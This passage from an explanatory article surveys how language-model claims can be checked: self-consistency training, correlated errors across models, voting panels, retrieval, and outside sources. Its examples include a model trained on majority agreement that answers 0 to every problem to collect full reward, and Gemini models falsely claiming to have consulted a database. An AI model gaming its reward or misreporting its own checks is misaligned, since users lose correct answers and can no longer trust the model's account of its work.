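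A made-up example shows how agreement alone can produce such a gain. Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly 60% of the time and another 30 correctly 40% of the time, and that its wrong answer to each of those 30 is always the same. Its accuracy across all 100 questions is 54%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%. But a majority vote over many samples would already have been right on the first 70 questions before training. Training makes a single answer match that vote, so the model now also gets the other 30 questions wrong every time.

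*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward for matching the majority pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports the same tendency in Qwen2.5-7B. Agreement between the model's answers rose much faster than when it was trained with correct answers, but its accuracy did not improve to match.

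The results of Shafayat and colleagues collapsed with further training. On their third training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model's reward suddenly jumped because it had begun to give the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. Every sample ended in 0, so each received the full reward.

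Repeated sampling can no longer detect errors in a model trained until its answers always agree. Every claim passes, so passing is not evidence of truth. Training for agreement removes the disagreements that made the check informative, even in the early stage, when accuracy is still rising.

Agolli describes the same loss for a model that judges its own conclusions. In his made-up example, an AI agent keeps 140 conclusions after a reviewer has warned it about them, and 95 of the 140 (68%) rest on sound reasoning. The agent then assesses them with a separate check, which approves 39 (38 of them sound) and rejects 101 (57 of them sound). A rejection therefore lowers the chance that a conclusion is sound from 68% to 56%, and an approval raises it to 97%. If training makes the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps, all 140 pass and the chance stays at 68%.

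The example also shows that a good checker can be wrong about most of the cases that matter. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions that the reviewer warned about, but it is wrong about 57 of the 101 that it rejects and the agent keeps. Agolli concludes that the agent should check these 101 conclusions further instead of automatically giving them up.

Correct answers in the training data can prevent some of this damage. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* trains a model to rank possible answers in the same order when producing them as when judging them, and adds examples with known labels. The model's judgements were at least as accurate as before in all five settings tested, and 14 to 17 percentage points more accurate on programming tasks. Its two rankings also became more alike, but the study did not measure whether the remaining disagreements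 were better or worse evidence of an error.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for self-consistency much more widely, because problems such as sycophancy only show up when someone compares several answers. They accept that a model could meet this goal by avoiding definite claims, and recommend combining it with ordinary training. One of their proposals is to train a model to predict how often it will be right. They note that the model cannot score these predictions itself, because scoring them requires an external source of truth.

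### Claims that a model can work out

A claim such as 13 × 745 = 9,685 is an exception to the limit, because its truth doesn't depend on any observation and a model can check it by calculation alone. The model can multiply 13 by 700 to get 9,100 and by 45 to get 585, and then add the two. The same calculation refutes GPT-4's earlier claim that 13 × 745 is 9,677. Proofs, logical deductions and many claims about what a short program does are also exceptions.

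For these claims, a self-check can do more than reveal what the model learned, because a reader can follow the steps without trusting the model. If every step of a proof is valid, the proof establishes its conclusion, even if the model found it only once in a hundred attempts. Reaching the same result repeatedly does not provide this support, because two calculations can share a mistake. Althoubi found that reasoning made models more likely to repeat their wrong answers to mathematics problems.

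This may be why training a model on its own judgements works comparatively well in mathematics. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to check their own solutions. On six sets of problems, these models solved about as many problems as models trained to produce solutions, and sometimes more, while using shorter reasoning.

Many everyday claims combine a calculation with a fact. If a model gives a painter's dates as 1840 and 1904, it can work out that the painter died aged 63 or 64, and it can check the subtraction by repeating it. But if the model learned the wrong year of birth, the age is still wrong, and only a source outside the model can correct the year.

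## What a second model or an outside document adds

An outside source can correct a model's errors. If a model has learned a false birth date, a birth register can supply the true one, and so can another language model that learned it. The check's value depends on how accurate the outside source is and whether it is wrong about the same claims as the model.

### What shared errors do to a check

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

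share of cases in which both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

How often two models are both wrong depends on their error rates and on how correlated their errors are. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time when their errors are correlated.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 yes/no questions. One model gets 100 wrong, and a checking model gets 50 wrong. The middle column uses a correlation of 0.25, the average Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers.

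| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 5 | 21 | 50 |
| Wrong answers that the checking model contradicts (of 100) | 95 | 79 | 50 |
| Right answers that it contradicts (of 900) | 45 | 29 | 0 |
| Chance that an answer is false if the models disagree | 68% | 73% | 100% |
| Chance that an answer is false if they agree | 0.6% | 2.4% | 5.3% |

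Shared errors mainly weaken the evidence that agreement provides. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.25, an answer that both give is four times as likely to be false as it would be if their errors were independent. Disagreement becomes slightly stronger evidence against the answer, because the checking model makes more of its mistakes on questions the other model also got wrong, and so contradicts fewer right answers.

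A disagreement is much weaker evidence if the checking model is the less accurate one. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a checking model only 70%, with independent errors. The likelihood ratio for a disagreement is then 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, and the original answer still has an 89% chance of being true.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that using one model's answers as the answer key for others made less accurate models look better than they were, because the key contained some of the same mistakes. It also made more accurate models look worse, because some of their right answers didn't match the key's wrong ones.

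### How often models share errors

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

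Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, since there are few wrong options and one is often more tempting than the rest. Open questions leave more room for different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Different models can still invent the same thing when they write freely. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the Rust programming language that referred to things that don't exist. About 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. A second model's use of a module name is some evidence that the module exists, but a programmer would do better to look it up.

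Davidson and colleagues had GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the same statements about facts that models have to remember. The table shows how often both models were wrong, and the ratio of that rate to the chance rate.

| | Both accepted a false statement | Both rejected a true statement |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing values | 3.0% (3.3 times chance) | 0.4% (2.3 times) |
| Basketball scores | 17.2% (2.3 times) | 2.4% (1.4 times) |
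| Lottery numbers | 40.2% (1.4 times) | 8.2% (1.3 times) |

The two models' errors overlapped most, relative to chance, on market data. A second model was still most useful there, because at least one of the two rejected 97% of the false statements. On lottery numbers the overlap was close to chance, but both models accepted so many false statements that their agreement was only weak evidence that a statement was true.

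Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in tests of 15 open models. On average, two models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, after an adjustment for their tendency to answer yes. If their errors were independent, this would happen 9.3% of the time, so the correlation accounts for the other 4.0 percentage points.

Choosing a checking model from another company is therefore less important than choosing an accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues also used classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher. *HalluScore* (2026) found a larger difference in how much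 models' errors overlapped. Two DeepSeek models had an overlap of 65.8%, while GPT-5 often had an overlap of less than 35% with other models, although it also made fewer errors.

### Adding more models

Asking many models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

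k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 human readers, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

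Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few wrong entries in the answer key would also look like shared failures.

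A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in the group. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

Other results favour using several models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared two ways of choosing among candidate answers written by either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B. On all seven reasoning benchmarks, choosing by agreement with a panel of other models picked right answers more often than using the writing model's own verdict. This is compatible with the failed votes, because a panel can be better than a model checking itself and still be worse than asking the most accurate model available.

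### Errors that a model always repeats

A second model helps most with errors that the first model repeats every time, which self-checks fail to catch. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such self-consistent errors.

The low overlap is encouraging, but it does not mean the errors are independent. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 5% of all questions, the 9.6% overlap would be about twice the chance rate. Llama 3.1 70B is also much larger than Qwen2.5-14B, so we would expect it to get many of these questions right.

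Tan and colleagues then used a second model to detect the errors. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, and trained a classifier to predict from its activations whether the answer was wrong. They combined this classifier's score with the score from a similar classifier for the first model. On trivia questions, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 0.85 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.79 to 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B.

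They also compared different second models, using science questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered. Its own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 |

Size mattered more than family here too, though using a different family helped a little at both sizes. An ordinary user can't run this check, or others that read a model's activations.

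### A second model for uncertain cases only

Running a second model on every answer can cost far more than the self-check. Xue and colleagues reduce the cost with a two-stage method that needs only the models' text:

1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1, and a small language model scores how far the answers disagree in meaning.
2. If the disagreement is below a low threshold, the method accepts the answer. If it is above a high threshold, the method rejects it.
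3. In between, a second model also answers ten times. The method accepts the original answer if the two models' answers agree closely enough, and otherwise rejects it.

One study tested 20 pairs of models, drawn from five older ones, on three sets of factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, AUROC rose over the self-check alone by up to about 0.10 on two sets and 0.07 on the third. A weaker second model also helped, but worked best when used only some of the time.

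Using the second model on only some of the questions saved a modest amount of computation. To keep 95% of the improvement, it had to check 72 to 87% of the questions, and to keep 70%, it had to check 40 to 49%. The extra computation, as a multiple of the self-check's, is roughly the share of questions checked times the size of the second model relative to the first. If a 70-billion-parameter model checks 78.5% of the answers from a 13-billion-parameter model, the extra computation is 0.785 × 70/13, or 4.2 times that of the self-check. If it checks every answer, the multiple is 5.4.

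A weakness of the method is that it accepts the most consistent answers without consulting the second model, so it also accepts self-consistent errors. The results of Tan and colleagues suggest that a second model could have caught many of these. Someone who can make only a few outside checks should therefore use some of them on important claims that passed, as well as on claims that failed.

### What happens when a model reads a retrieved passage

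Checking claims against documents is an older field than detecting errors from a model's own behaviour. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the two have developed mostly separately, with different benchmarks and measures. Many chatbots now combine them through *retrieval*, in which a program searches for relevant text and puts it in the model's context before the model answers.

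Tran tested whether retrieval corrects persistent errors, meaning wrong answers that a model kept when asked again. The test used 441 such errors made on trivia questions by four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each question, a standard keyword method ranked the sentences in a set of related documents, and Tran showed the model one sentence as a retrieved note.

The top-ranked sentence repaired only 22 to 27% of the errors, mainly because it contained the right answer in 111 of the 441 cases. The model corrected itself 81% of the time when the sentence contained the answer, compared with 6% when it didn't. Tran then picked the top-ranked sentence with the answer and the top-ranked one without it. Depending on the model, sentences with the answer repaired 67 to 76% of the errors, and those without it repaired 2 to 12%. The highest figure for sentences without the answer rose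 to 16% when a language model helped decide which replies were correct, in place of simple text matching.

When Tran showed sentences without the answer to models that had answered correctly, the models' accuracy also fell, from 100% to between 30% and 78%. A change of answer after reading such a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. Even if every wrong answer had changed, a change would be only 4.5 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one in the most stable models, and 1.4 times as likely in the least stable.

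Keeping only passages that contain the right answer would avoid much of this harm, but that requires having the answer already. Tran tried a filter that used the model's own answer instead, and it repaired only 2 to 12% of the errors. Tran did not test the larger commercial models, which may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

A person can avoid the problem by reading the passage. For example, a sentence about a bridge's architect neither supports nor contradicts a model's claim about when the bridge opened, whatever the model answers after reading the sentence.

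### Why a document is also only evidence

A relevant document can still be wrong, and the evidence it provides has a likelihood ratio, just as evidence from a self-check does. A birth register rarely contradicts a true birth date, but an anonymous web page may do so fairly often.

A document can also share the model's error. If a model learned a false date from a website, a search may return that same website, and the match shows only that the claim is grounded in a source. The same can happen with papers that look scientific, such as the preprints about bixonimania, an invented disease.

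Language models now write some of the documents that a search returns. Davidson and colleagues mention this as a limitation of retrieval, and add that a model still has to judge which retrieved answer is right. If a model invents a module name and somebody publishes a tutorial in which the model used it, a later search for the name will find the tutorial. A page's date can help, since a page from before the model's release cannot have copied from it, though the model may have learned from the page.

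A model's report that it consulted a source also doesn't show that it did. Davidson and colleagues found that Gemini models often claimed to check a database before judging a statement. As far as the researchers knew, the models had no web search in these tests, so any check would have been a self-check. A link or an exact reference is more useful than such a report because the user can look it up.

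### Matching the check to the claim

A user can check whether a book or paper exists by searching for its exact title or looking in a library catalogue. Suppose a catalogue lists 95% of real papers and no invented ones. Real titles are then missing 5% of the time and invented titles are always missing, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. In the earlier example, a failed self-check raised the probability that one of GPT-4's titles was invented from 47% to 78%. If the title is also missing from the catalogue, that probability rises to about 99%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because obscure papers are more likely both to fail the self-check and to be missing from the catalogue. If the catalogue does list the title, the paper exists even if the self-check failed, but the user still has to read it to find out whether it supports the model's claim about it.

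Officeholders, prices and records change, so a user checking a claim about them needs a source that covers the date in question. If a model says that Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, a page from 2022 that names him as governor would seem to confirm the error. An official page from 2024 would correct it.

A user checking a fact that doesn't change, such as a birth date or the year of a treaty, needs a record made close to the event or sources that obtained the information separately. If neither is available, a second model is a reasonable substitute. It should be at least as accurate as the first on the subject, and the user should ask it an open question in a new session, without mentioning the disputed claim.

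*Claims that can be worked out.* A calculator settles whether 13 × 745 is 9,677, and running a short program shows what it prints for a given input. These tools can fail, such as when someone enters the wrong number, but they don't share the mistakes the model learned. For a mathematical proof, a proof checker such as Lean tests every step against fixed logical rules. If it rejects the proof, the theorem may still be true, since the proof may just have a gap. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original claim.
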